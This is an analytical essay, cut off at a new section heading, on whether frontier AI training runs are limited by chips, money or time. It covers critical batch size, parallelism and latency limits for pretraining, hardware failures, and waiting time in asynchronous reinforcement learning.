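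If a large part of a developer's new chips does go to training, the case for a longer run is weaker. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips now and will have 400,000 of the same kind in nine months. It can train on the first 100,000 for a year, or wait nine months and train on all 400,000 for three months. Both runs finish on the same day with the same compute. The later run uses newer methods, and until it starts, the developer can use all its chips for other work. A developer that expects its capacity to grow this fast has little reason to train for a year. If the new chips are two years away, the long run looks much better.

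The strongest evidence for a shortage of chips comes from Anthropic. The company says in its prospectus, as Tom's Hardware reports, that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment". It also buys extra capacity at short notice, which a company short of money would be unlikely to do because such capacity usually costs more per unit.

Anthropic kept most of its compute for itself even though customers were waiting. Tom's Hardware estimates that in the first half of 2026 at most 27 per cent of its compute spending went to serving paying customers and up to 7 per cent to free use, leaving at least 66 per cent for training, research and the company's own use of Claude. So Anthropic seems to value an additional chip for research at least as highly as the revenue that chip would earn from customers. The prospectus doesn't disclose how the company decides the split, and the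 research figure doesn't separate out final runs.

Anthropic's suppliers are also its competitors. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, quotes a warning in the company's prospectus that they could "prioritize their own compute needs". Prospectuses list almost every conceivable risk, so this warning alone is weak evidence. According to reports on a leaked version of the filing, cited in RTTNews' *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026), the company was already struggling to get enough capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

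Anthropic was short of chips in 2026 partly because it had too little money, or too little confidence, to order more in 2025. It links its 2026 results to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months earlier. Its revenue in the first half of 2025 was $1.16 billion, a fourteenth of what it earned a year later, so it could hardly have ordered enough chips to meet today's demand.

A frontier developer that needs more compute can also try to outbid other users for existing chips. Epoch AI estimates that the five frontier developers with the most compute together had less than half of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. Prices per GPU-hour rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the supply of tokens is growing by a factor of 3 to 4 a year, and demand by a factor of about 10. These estimates are informal, but if they are roughly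 right, bidding for chips will get more expensive.

Of the three limits, the price of the final run is the least likely to constrain the largest developers. They mainly lack chips they can spare from serving customers and running experiments, and the release date determines how far they can compensate by training longer. For companies the size of MiniMax and Z.ai, the budget is the first limit.

xAI doesn't fit this pattern well. It had the equivalent of only about 615,000 H100s at the end of 2025, roughly a third of OpenAI's total, yet its Grok 4 had used several times as much training compute as GPT-5. A company can train a larger model with fewer chips if it gives less of its compute to other things. In 2026 xAI then rented all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic, which a company that was short of chips for training would hardly do unless it needed the money more. It was also planning to expand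 Colossus 2 to the equivalent of about 1.4 million H100s, so it had not given up on large runs.

xAI was also reportedly training seven models at once on Colossus 2. If doubling the chips really halved the time, this would be a poor way to meet a deadline. Suppose that each of seven equally large models needs the whole site for one month. If xAI trains them one after another, the first is ready after one month, the last after seven, and the average after four. If it trains all seven side by side on a seventh of the chips each, none is ready until the seventh month.

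xAI could have several reasons for training the models at the same time. They may have different purposes, teams may be ready to start at different times, and xAI may not have been in a hurry to finish any one of them. The reason may also be technical, because beyond some number of chips, adding more to a single run may no longer make it much faster.

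## How far more chips can replace more time

Adding chips shortens a training run only if the chips can share the work. Much of pretraining is easy to share, because thousands of chips can process different pieces of text at once, but some steps must happen in sequence. A language model has layers, often around a hundred, and each layer works on the output of the one before. To update the weights, the chips pass text forward through all the layers, then work backwards to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error. Each update starts from the weights produced by the previous one, so it can't begin until that one has finished.

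A training run takes at least the number of updates multiplied by the shortest possible time per update, however many chips the developer has. The developer can shorten the run by putting more text into each update, so that fewer are needed, or by splitting each update among more chips, so that each finishes sooner, but both methods work well only up to a point.

### The critical batch size

The batch size is the amount of text, counted in tokens, that the model processes for each update. The chips use the batch to estimate the gradient, the direction in which changing the weights would reduce the error fastest. This estimate is noisy when the batch is small, and enlarging the batch averages out some of the noise, which allows a bigger update. Once the estimate is nearly exact, more text hardly improves it.

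McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, derived a formula for the improvement from one update with a batch of size *B*:

*improvement = largest possible improvement / (1 + B_noise/B)*

The gradient noise scale, *B_noise*, measures how much the gradients of single examples vary compared with the size of the average gradient. When the batch size *B* is far below *B_noise*, doubling it almost doubles the improvement from each update. When the two are equal, each update improves the model half as much as it would with a perfect gradient.

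For a whole run, let *S* be the number of updates and *E* the number of examples needed to reach a given level of performance, and let *S_min* and *E_min* be the lowest possible values of each. Then

*(S/S_min − 1) × (E/E_min − 1) = 1*

The critical batch size is *B_crit = E_min/S_min*, which should be close to the average noise scale over the run. With a constant batch size, *E* equals *B* × *S*, and the formula gives the trade-off between time and compute:

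| Batch size, relative to critical | Updates, relative to minimum | Data and compute, relative to minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 0.2 | 6 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 11 |

Suppose a developer doubles the batch size and the number of chips together, so that each update takes as long as before. Going from 0.1 to 0.2 times the critical batch size cuts the training time by 45 per cent and uses 9 per cent more compute. Going from 1 to 2 times the critical batch size cuts the time by only 25 per cent and uses 50 per cent more compute.

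McCandlish and colleagues tested the theory on eight tasks, from recognising handwritten digits to playing Dota 2. The noise scale predicted the largest useful batch to within about a factor of ten. It also grew during training as the models improved, so large batches waste less compute late in a run than early on.

How far future runs can replace time with chips depends on how the critical batch size grows with scale. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, trained language models with 85 million to 1.2 billion weights. They defined the critical batch size more strictly than the 2018 formula does, as the point where a run needs 20 per cent more updates than perfect scaling would give, which is roughly a fifth of the 2018 value. It grew in proportion to the amount of training data raised to the power 0.47, and hardly at all with the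 size of the model. Ten times as much data therefore allows batches about three times as large, but the run still needs 3.4 times as many updates.

Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* gives the fitted batch size as 17.75 × *D*^0.47 tokens, where *D* is the number of training tokens. For Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, that is about 28 million tokens a batch, or 550,000 updates. A 72-day run would allow 11 seconds for each update. This is a long extrapolation, since the runs behind the fit used at most about 25 billion tokens. But Epoch AI cites speculation that GPT-4's batches reached 60 million tokens, about twice the size estimated here.

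### Splitting an update among chips

Developers have four main ways of dividing an update:

- In data parallelism, each group of chips has its own copy of the model and processes part of the batch. The groups then add up their gradients before the weights change.
- In pipeline parallelism, different chips hold different layers and pass their results along. Chips that hold later layers would sit idle at first, so developers cut the batch into small pieces that follow each other through the layers.
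- In tensor parallelism, several chips share a single matrix multiplication, the operation that makes up most of the arithmetic in a layer. They have to combine results after every one or two multiplications, so developers usually keep this within a small group of chips with very fast links.
- Expert parallelism applies only to sparse models, in which each token uses only some of the weights. The weights form separate "experts", and different chips hold different experts.

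Large runs combine these methods. Falcon-180B used 64-way data parallelism, 8-way pipeline parallelism and 8-way tensor parallelism, for a total of 64 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 GPUs.

The more finely a developer splits the work, the more data the chips have to move for each operation. Multiplying two square matrices with *d* rows takes about 2*d*³ operations, but the chip reads and writes only about 3*d*² numbers. If *d* halves, the arithmetic falls by a factor of eight and the data by a factor of four, so each operation needs twice as much data. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that an H100 working with 8-bit numbers needs matrices with about 900 rows to stay busy. With smaller matrices, it has to wait for data from memory, and the links between chips are even slower than memory.

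Extra chips remain useful after data movement becomes the bottleneck, but each one adds less. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect utilisation to fall roughly with the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips. Ten times as many chips would then do 4.6 to 5.6 times as much work in the same time, so a developer could still save time by paying about twice as much per FLOP.

### Limits for a three-month run

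To find where this begins, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated pretraining on clusters of different sizes, searching for the fastest way to split each run. They assumed 20 training tokens per weight, the ratio that the widely used Chinchilla scaling law recommends for getting the best model from a given amount of compute. For a dense model (one that uses all its weights for every token) trained for three months on H100s in groups of eight, utilisation fell below 80 per cent of what a single chip can sustain once the run's total compute reached about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The threshold for the older A100 was slightly higher, at 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, because arithmetic speed increased more from the A100 to the H100 than memory and link speeds did.

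A run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 90 days would need about 6.5 million H100s, assuming 40 per cent utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic. That is nearly four times all the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025. At $3.50 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $49 billion. A developer would run short of chips or money well before reaching this limit.

Latency sets a much higher limit, but one that no number of chips can overcome. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph measured a minimum of about 4.5 microseconds for a matrix multiplication on an A100, however small the matrices. Sending results between chips adds a delay of similar size, so they assumed 9 microseconds per operation. In their simplified model, each layer needs two matrix multiplications on the way forward and two on the way back. For a model with 100 layers, the shortest possible update therefore takes

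*4 × 100 × 9 microseconds = 3.6 milliseconds*

A 90-day run has time for about 2.2 billion such updates. With 4 million tokens in each batch, the model would see 8.6 × 10¹⁵ tokens. At 20 tokens per weight, it could have 430 trillion weights. With six operations per weight and token, the largest possible run is

*6 × (4.3 × 10¹⁴) × (8.6 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 2 × 10³¹ FLOP*

Chips in such a run would spend most of their time waiting. If the developer also wanted good utilisation, latency alone would limit the run to about a ninth of this.

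### Why training for longer raises the limits so much

Tripling the duration of a training run triples the number of updates it can fit, and so the number of tokens. A model trained on three times as many tokens should also have three times as many weights. Training compute is proportional to weights multiplied by tokens, so the latency limit rises ninefold, to about 2 × 10³² FLOP for a nine-month run.

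The limit for efficient training follows the same square law. A model with three times as many weights has more work in each update, so three times as many chips can share it without losing efficiency. Those chips also run for three times as long, which raises the limit ninefold, from 2 × 10²⁸ to about 1.8 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Near these limits, a longer run lets a developer use more chips efficiently, in addition to making up for a shortage of them.

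Turning the square law around gives the shortest run for a given amount of compute. The figures below follow from the limits above.

| Training compute | Shortest run with good utilisation | H100s needed for it | Shortest possible run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 14 days | 1.0 million | 10 hours |
| 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 90 days | 6.5 million | 2.7 days |
| 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 285 days | 21 million | 8.5 days |

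The top row is about the size of Grok 4, which Epoch AI lists as the largest known training run. If all that compute went into pretraining, a developer with a million H100s could finish in two weeks. With about 160,000, the same run would take three months. So the need to run pretraining steps one after another doesn't explain why frontier runs take three months. With enough chips, developers could cut them to about a sixth of that time at little extra cost.

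Grok 4 used about a fortieth of the compute at which efficiency starts to fall in a three-month run. GPT-6 Astra may have used about a twenty-sixth, or 7.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, assuming the equivalent of 250,000 H100s ran for 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation. The 90 days are a guess. If frontier compute keeps growing fivefold a year, runs would reach this efficiency limit between late 2027 and late 2028. Training for nine months instead of three would delay this by less than a year and a half. The latency limit is over 40,000 times the compute of Grok 4, more than six years away at the same growth rate.

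The bottom row of the table shows the size of training run that Epoch AI projected for 2030 from past growth. On H100s, a run that size would be ten times too large to train efficiently in three months, but almost small enough to train efficiently in nine. Training time could then become a binding constraint for technical reasons, if developers had the 21 million chips and neither hardware nor methods had improved.

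### How uncertain the limits are

The limits depend on the square of several quantities, so small errors in those quantities matter. If a model needs half as many layers, the latency limit is four times as high. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph say their estimates are accurate only to within one or two orders of magnitude. The next table shows how much the limit for efficient three-month runs on H100s changes under other assumptions.

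| Assumption | Limit for efficient training (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Main estimate for dense models | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| Sparse models | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| Latency ten times lower | 1 × 10²⁹ |
| All chips linked as fast as the eight in one group | 4 × 10²⁹ |
| Both hardware improvements together | 5 × 10³¹ |
| Batch size grows as Zhang and colleagues found | 3 × 10³⁰ |
| Batch size grows as a 2024 DeepSeek paper suggests | 3 × 10³³ |

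The limit depends most on batch size. The main estimate assumes it grows with the sixth root of training compute, on the theory that the noise scale rises as a model's remaining error falls. Data from Zhang and colleagues imply faster growth, which Epoch AI calculates would raise the limit by about two orders of magnitude. Faster growth would also make duration matter more. Tripling the length of a run would raise the limits about sixteenfold instead of ninefold, because the larger dataset also allows larger batches.

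The DeepSeek figure in the last row is the least convincing. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) distinguishes the critical batch size from the *optimal* one, which gives the best final model. Zhang and colleagues class DeepSeek's work as a study of the optimal batch size, so it may not show how far developers can enlarge batches to save time. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph themselves consider the resulting limit rather optimistic.

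There is even less evidence on depth. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph used the models in the Chinchilla study to infer how the number of layers grows, but that study hadn't tested whether those depths were best. Another estimate by Epoch AI shows how much depth matters. It assumes batches of 60 million tokens, nine months of training and 120 microseconds per layer, and gets a latency limit of 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. That is below the 2 × 10³² above, despite batches 15 times as large, partly because each layer takes longer and partly because the figures imply a model with more than 800 layers instead of 100.

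Wider, shallower models would help if they worked as well as deeper ones. Zhang and colleagues enlarged a model with 151 million weights to 604 million, once by making it wider and once by making it deeper, and found almost the same critical batch size both times. A developer could therefore choose a wide model without using smaller batches. Epoch AI cites experiments that removed up to half of the middle layers from trained models with little loss of performance, but a model may still need those layers during training.

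For sparse models, the result depends on whether sparsity allows larger batches. At a fixed batch size, a model that uses an eighth of its weights for each token has a latency limit eight times lower, because it does less arithmetic in the same number of steps. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed, without measurements to confirm it, that the critical batch size grows with the square root of sparsity, which would cancel this effect.

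Commercial developers often train on more than the 20 tokens per weight assumed in these calculations. Meta used about 39 for Llama 3.1 405B, and the higher ratio makes the model cheaper to run for its quality. Doubling the tokens per weight halves the latency limit, because the available time fixes the number of tokens and the model must therefore be half the size.

### Newer work on batch size

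Research since 2024 mostly suggests that developers can use larger batches than the main estimate assumes, though all of it involves small models. *Power Lines* (2025) found that the critical batch size grows as a power of the number of training tokens. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) proposes a scaling law in which batches can be too small to be most efficient, as well as too large.

*Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) measured the critical batch size during the training of two open models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights. It was near zero at the start, rose quickly and then levelled off. When the researchers enlarged the batch during training to match, the smaller model reached a slightly better result with 43 per cent fewer updates. If a frontier developer could cut updates by the same share, the latency limit would rise about threefold. Frontier developers may already have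 some of this gain, since GPT-4's batches reportedly grew during training too. However, the levelling off casts some doubt on the main estimate, which relies on the critical batch size continuing to rise as the model improves.

Larger batches may also be possible with a newer optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into corrections. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) trained a small model on 10.4 billion tokens with batches of 256,000 to 2 million tokens. The final error hardly changed, so even the largest batch was below the critical size. For that much data, the formula from Zhang and colleagues gives a critical size of about 0.9 million tokens. The two studies define the threshold differently, so the new optimiser may not be the reason for the gap. If it did double the usable batch size at every scale, the latency limit would rise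 fourfold.

### Faster links and training at several sites

Hardware makers can also raise the limits by linking more chips at high speed. The simulated H100 clusters had fast links only within groups of eight, while Nvidia's Blackwell systems can connect 72 chips this way. In the hypothetical case, fast links between all chips raised the limit for efficient training twentyfold, so groups of 72 should achieve part of that gain. But each Blackwell chip is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 and needs data correspondingly faster, the same problem that put the H100 behind the A100.

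When no single site has enough chips, a developer can train one model across several sites. Google reportedly did this for Gemini Ultra. The simplest method is data parallelism between sites, in which each site processes part of every batch and exchanges gradients with the others before updating the model.

The distance between data centres is not a serious obstacle on its own. Epoch AI considered American data centres on an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre. A signal takes about 55 milliseconds to go round the loop, and each update needs two rounds. At that rate, the sites could make 240 million updates in 300 days, enough for a run of about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP with batches of 60 million tokens.

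The amount of data the sites must exchange is a bigger problem than latency. For a model with 16 trillion weights, a connection through a single 2024 switch would need about 5 seconds per update, which limits a 300-day run to 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Sites can use many switches and fibres in parallel, and Epoch AI expected connections by 2030 to be fast enough for 3 × 10²⁹ to 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. Training for longer raises this limit less than it raises the limit from latency. A larger model needs more updates and more time to exchange each one, so the limit rises only in proportion to the length of the run, and a nine-month run can use three times as much compute as a three-month run.

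Developers can reduce this traffic by having each site train its copy of the model separately for a while between exchanges. Google's Decoupled DiLoCo does this, but it is unclear whether it works as well for models a hundred times larger than those Google tested. If it does, a developer short of chips at its biggest site could also use chips at its other sites instead of extending the run.

These limits also bear on why xAI was reportedly training seven models at once on Colossus 2. By the main estimate of these limits, the site at its planned size, equivalent to 1.4 million H100s, could train a single model efficiently in any run longer than about three weeks, so data movement was probably not the reason. But if that estimate is ten times too high, which its authors would not rule out, a single model would have to train for more than six months to use the whole site efficiently. Training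 several models at once would then make sense.

### Hardware failures

The more chip-hours a run uses, the more failures its developer should expect. Meta's run on about 16,000 chips was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, which is about once every 2.8 hours, or once every 45,000 chip-hours. Meta lost less than a tenth of its time, so it lost an average of at most 17 minutes per interruption.

At the same failure rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips would stop every 27 minutes. If each recovery also took 17 minutes, the cluster would lose nearly 40 per cent of its time. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs, so it presumably had more reliable hardware, recovered faster or kept most of the chips working while it replaced the faulty ones. Systems like Decoupled DiLoCo make the last option easier, because when one group of chips fails, the others can carry on.

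Replacing time with chips doesn't change the expected number of interruptions, but each one wastes more chip-hours. Running 100,000 chips for 90 days uses the same number of chip-hours as running 50,000 for 180 days, and at Meta's rate each run should have about 4,700 interruptions. If every interruption stops the whole cluster for the same length of time, the larger cluster loses twice as many chip-hours. This gives developers a modest reason to prefer longer runs on fewer chips.

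Erdil and Schneider-Joseph left failures out of their simulation, so real clusters will do somewhat worse than it predicts. They expect failures to be manageable even with a million GPUs or more, and Epoch AI doesn't see failures as a fundamental limit to scaling.

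## Waiting time in reinforcement learning

The text for pretraining exists before the run starts, so each update to the weights takes only seconds, and the limits from batch size and latency are far above today's runs. Reinforcement learning involves a longer wait because the model produces its own training data by attempting tasks, and a single attempt can take minutes or hours.

In the simplest version, the model attempts each task in a batch several times, and a program or another model scores the finished attempts. A group of chips called the trainer then uses the scores to update the weights. The chips that generate attempts load the new weights, and the loop starts again.

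More chips let the model make more attempts at once but hardly shorten any one of them. The model writes an attempt one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before. On practical tasks it also has to wait for tools, such as a program running its tests. If an update needs the whole batch, it can't start until the longest attempt has finished. A run with *U* updates therefore lasts at least

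*U × (longest attempt + scoring + update)*

If a run has 1,000 updates and each update has to wait for eight-hour attempts, the attempts alone take 8,000 hours, or 333 days. That is longer than Epoch AI's nine-month ceiling for a whole run, and adding chips would not shorten it.

Both numbers are plausible. *PipelineRL* (Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2025) used 1,000 updates to teach a small model to solve maths problems. A model writing 35 tokens a second needs about eight hours to write a million tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord guesses that an attempt takes about that many tokens on the hardest tasks that OpenAI's o3 succeeded at half the time (*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025).

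Attempts in published experiments are mostly much shorter. In *RL Systems Mind the Gap*, Chen, Cheang and Patel (2026) trained open models on programming tasks for the research firm SemiAnalysis. In one run, the model produced 1.95 usable attempts a second and each update used 512 of them, so an update came every 4.4 minutes and 1,000 would take three days. But the slowest attempts can take far longer than the rest, and one in another run took 7,500 seconds. If every update had to wait for an attempt that long, 1,000 updates would take 87 days.

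### Generating and training at the same time

In the simple loop, the trainer sits idle while the model attempts tasks. If the same chips handle both training and task attempts, they also have to keep switching between the two jobs, as *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. Developers can instead give each job its own chips and run both at once, which is called asynchronous reinforcement learning.

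The cost is that the model learns from attempts made by an older version of itself. The lag of an attempt is the number of updates the trainer has made since the attempt began. If attempts take a time *A* and the developer tolerates a lag of *k* updates, the trainer can make at most *k* updates during each attempt, so the run lasts at least

*U × A / k*

For 1,000 updates, this gives:

| Length of an attempt | Lag of 1 | Lag of 8 | Lag of 16 |
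|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 7 days | 21 hours | 10 hours |
| 8 hours | 333 days | 42 days | 21 days |
| 1 day | 2.7 years | 125 days | 63 days |
| 1 week | 19 years | 2.4 years | 1.2 years |

A lag of one is the safest choice. *StreamRL* (2025) found that it did not harm the model's performance or convergence. *Motif 3* (2026) used the same limit, discarding any attempt more than one update old and making the trainer wait if no fresh batch was ready. But a lag of one only removes the wait for scoring and updating. Each update still waits for about one full attempt, so the eight-hour example still takes 333 days.

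Larger lags are common in practice. In their talk *Scaling to Long Horizons*, Taylor and Taylor (2026), two founders of the reinforcement learning company General Reasoning, say that in their experience a lag of up to eight updates is normally acceptable. Chen and colleagues allowed a lag of 16 updates in two of their runs. Either lag would make eight-hour attempts manageable, but not week-long ones.

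Old attempts can mislead the trainer because they show the consequences of choices that the current model might no longer make. A common correction gives each token a weight:

*w = min(c, probability under the current model / probability under the model that wrote it)*

The cap *c*, which Piché and colleagues set at 5, stops a few unusual tokens from dominating the update. With *N* weighted samples, the share that remains useful is roughly

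*(sum of w)² / (N × sum of w²)*

If four samples have weights of 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, the result is 16/22, so they are worth about 73 per cent as much as four fresh ones. Capping the weights brings back some of the bias that the weighting was meant to remove.

Language models may be unusually sensitive to this problem. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative blog post, contrasts them with older game-playing systems, which could learn from attempts of almost any age. It suggests that pretraining tunes a language model's weights so finely that a small error in the direction of an update does damage. The experiments with lags of one to 16 suggest that asynchronous training can work despite any such sensitivity, but they don't show that much larger lags would be safe.

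### Replacing the weights during an attempt

PipelineRL reduces the harm from lag by giving the model new weights while it is still working on an attempt. The chips pause briefly, load the weights and continue from the same token. The end of a long attempt therefore comes from a recent version of the model, even though the beginning came from an old one.

Piché and colleagues tested this on a model with 7 billion weights, using 48 H100s to generate attempts and 80 to train. They compared it with a conventional method, which generates one large batch of attempts and makes several updates from it before generating more. With 32 updates per batch, the conventional method took about twice as long to reach the same average score, and with 64 its training broke down.

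The twofold gain is approximate because part of the conventional method's speed is an estimate from a smaller setup. In a separate simulation with the same maximum lag for both methods, PipelineRL was up to 1.57 times as fast. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of open models, reports using the same technique and training up to four times as fast on the same chips, with no loss of accuracy.

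Some tokens in the PipelineRL experiment had a lag of more than 50,000 attempts, or about 49 updates, but the share of useful data was about the same as for the conventional method with only eight updates per batch. If a frontier model could tolerate a maximum lag of 49 updates, the 333-day example would shrink to about a week, though this is a big extrapolation from a small model and short maths problems.

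The method is also subject to the trade-off between chips and time. Doubling the number of chips doubles the rate at which attempts arrive, but also doubles the lag of the earliest tokens, because the trainer makes twice as many updates during each attempt. Piché and colleagues expect that, with enough chips, learning speed will depend on how fast the model can write a single attempt and how long its environment takes to respond.

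Updating the weights while the model is writing also has a smaller technical drawback. The model stores intermediate results from earlier tokens, and after an update these still come from the old weights. Recalculating them would slow the run, and Piché and colleagues found that keeping them made the attempts only slightly less like those of the current model. *Motif 3* also kept them.

### Cutting long attempts short

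A developer can also avoid waiting for the slowest attempts. In one of their runs, Chen and colleagues started more attempts than they needed and threw away the unfinished or faulty ones once they had enough. They discarded 60 per cent, so they started 2.5 attempts for each one they used. Discarding slow attempts could also bias the training, since those may be the ones that show how to do long tasks.

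A fixed limit on length has a similar effect. In another run, 3 to 8 per cent of attempts reached the 128,000-token limit. Raising the limit would have let more of them finish, but the batch would have taken longer.

With partial rollouts, the developer saves an unfinished attempt and continues it in a later batch. The trainer no longer has to wait for the attempt to finish, but the first part becomes more outdated with every update to the model. The developer also has to save the model's working environment, including any files the model has changed. When Chen and colleagues tried partial rollouts, the trainer still spent 60 per cent of its time waiting.

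Across their runs, trainers waited between 30 and 74 per cent of the time, even though generation and training overlapped. Adding attempts also caused delays, because each one needed a sandbox, an isolated environment for running code. When one team tried 960 attempts at once, some sandboxes took an hour to start. The team had exceeded its account's limits with the sandbox provider, so this was not a fundamental barrier, but it shows that equipment other than chips can run short.

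### Scoring partial progress and using shorter tasks

When attempts last weeks, the developer needs a way to train on them before they end. Taylor and Taylor propose training a second model, called a value model or critic, to estimate how well an unfinished attempt will turn out. If the critic could score an eight-hour attempt every hour, the trainer could make an update every hour, and 1,000 updates would take 42 days without using old data.

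The developer then has to train two models, and the second model's mistakes carry over into the first's training. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* claims that value functions have so far performed worse on language models than simple methods that wait for the final score. Taylor and Taylor are more hopeful, but their talk doesn't measure how much a value model speeds up training on long tasks.

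Shorter tasks avoid the wait altogether, and developers can choose ones that train the model on parts of a longer job. Keeping these tasks hard enough is difficult. The most common open method, GRPO, compares each attempt with the average score of other attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing from a task on which every attempt succeeds. In one of Chen and colleagues' runs, every attempt succeeded on 55 per cent of the problems, and the average score stayed flat.

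Skills learned on short tasks may also not carry over to long ones. Taylor and Taylor tested frontier models on a simulated year of betting on English football, starting with £100,000. Every model lost money on average. Taylor and Taylor blame the losses partly on the industry's focus on coding and procedural tasks, where few solutions are acceptable and the model doesn't need to explore many strategies. The test didn't isolate the length of the training tasks, so it supports their explanation only weakly.

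### How much a long attempt teaches

Ord argues that a model learns very little from each long attempt, which would make the waiting matter more. In pretraining, the model gets about 3 bits of information per token for most of the run, because each prediction is compared with the actual next token. In reinforcement learning with a simple pass or fail, it gets at most one bit per attempt. That is less than 0.0001 bits per token for an attempt of over 10,000 tokens, and about a millionth of a bit per token for an attempt of a million tokens.

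The model gets the full bit only if it succeeds half the time. With a success rate *p*, the information is

*−p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)*

The outcome of a pass-or-fail task carries 0.47 bits of information per attempt when the model succeeds 90 per cent of the time, and 0.08 bits when it succeeds 99 per cent of the time. The model therefore learns less per attempt from tasks that are short because it already does them well.

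A reinforcement learning run with 1,000 updates and 512 attempts per update would provide at most 512,000 bits, or 64 kilobytes. At 3 bits per token, the pretraining text of Llama 3.1 405B provided about 6 terabytes. Yet reinforcement learning has clearly made models much better at mathematics and programming, so the number of bits can't be a good measure of what models gain from training.

Ord acknowledges that his figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, that a score for partial success can carry more than one bit, and that much pretraining text is of little use. His best guess is that reinforcement learning produces deep but narrow skills, so models will improve less in areas that developers haven't specifically trained them in.

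*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* replies that the few bits are useful because the score measures success at the task directly, whereas predicting the next token helps with the task only incidentally. As evidence, the post points out that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts works less well than reinforcement learning on the same kind of data, even though imitation gives the model a signal on every token. The post accepts that so few bits limit reinforcement learning to small changes in a model that is already good. This explanation is plausible, but the post reports no experiments of its own.

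Calendar time depends more on the number of updates than on the number of bits, because a developer can get more bits per update by running more attempts in parallel, which takes more chips but no extra time. According to the same post, strong gains can appear after as few as ten updates. Even if the updates run one after another, ten with eight-hour attempts take just over three days, and 100 take 33 days.

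Ord's later paper, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, estimates from OpenAI's benchmark results that reinforcement learning needs 10,000 times as much compute to match the gain from letting a model use 100 times as much compute when it answers. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that there is little data on scaling reinforcement learning, and that the cost of reaching a given capability falls fast. If Ord is right, developers will run short of compute for reinforcement learning even when they have time for it.

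### Why longer tasks have not slowed progress

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, asked in the first question of his *Blog prize for the big questions about AI* (entries due by 10 May 2026) why progress seemed as fast as before, or faster, when there were two reasons to expect it to slow. As tasks get longer, a model may have to do days of work before anyone can tell whether it succeeded, so each unit of compute yields less feedback. Developers had also already increased the compute for reinforcement learning by several orders of magnitude and couldn't soon do so again.

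Goedecke's *Why hasn't longer-horizon training slowed AI progress?* offers three explanations. Companies may have learned to use their compute far more efficiently, often by fixing simple bugs. People may be unable to judge how fast models are improving once the models roughly match their own abilities. And models can become more useful through traits other than intelligence, such as persistence or familiarity with their tools, which may take little extra compute.

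He gives no measurements, but the experiments with asynchronous training support his first explanation. Speed-ups of two to four times are large, and more are possible because trainers are idle for up to 74 per cent of the time. But they can't offset longer tasks indefinitely. Even a fourfold speed-up only restores the original pace if attempts take four times as long.

*Why is AI still scaling?* disputes that reinforcement learning is the main source of progress. It attributes more of the progress to better pretraining, better data and better products built around the models. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues more generally that steady trends come from many hard-won advances, without which progress would have slowed. Under either explanation, delays in reinforcement learning could be growing while gains elsewhere hide them.

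The simplest explanation is that attempts during training still take little clock time. At the speed of Chen and colleagues' first run, 1,000 updates take days, and with a modest lag they would take no more than a few weeks even if each attempt lasted eight hours. This explanation fits the measurements best, but they come from open models, and frontier companies may already train on much longer tasks.

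Delay may affect research first. Epoch AI notes that if attempts take weeks, researchers must also wait weeks to learn whether a new method works. An experiment that needs 100 updates, with eight-hour attempts and a lag of eight, would take just over four days, and ten in a row would take about 42 days. Researchers can run some experiments side by side, but they often need one result before they can choose the next test. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher quoted by Epoch AI, called this "the strongest case for long timelines".

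### Whether post-training now takes as long as pretraining

There seem to be no public figures comparing pretraining and post-training for a recent frontier model. One reason post-training could take a long time is its low chip utilisation. In one of Chen and colleagues' runs, the trainer reached 10.5 per cent of its chips' peak speed, and Piché and colleagues treat about 10 per cent as typical for generating attempts. Pretraining reaches about 40 per cent. On the same number of chips, reinforcement learning would therefore take as long as pretraining if it needed only a quarter as much arithmetic.

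The limited evidence on dates suggests shorter periods. In May 2026, xAI's V9-Medium was two to three weeks from its expected release and still had to go through reinforcement learning. OpenAI and Anthropic have been releasing new versions every four to ten weeks. A single round of post-training therefore probably takes weeks, unless companies overlap the rounds. Several rounds on the same base model can still take longer in total than its pretraining did. This may have happened with DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek apparently kept improving for more than eight months.

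## What happens to compute growth if runs stop getting longer

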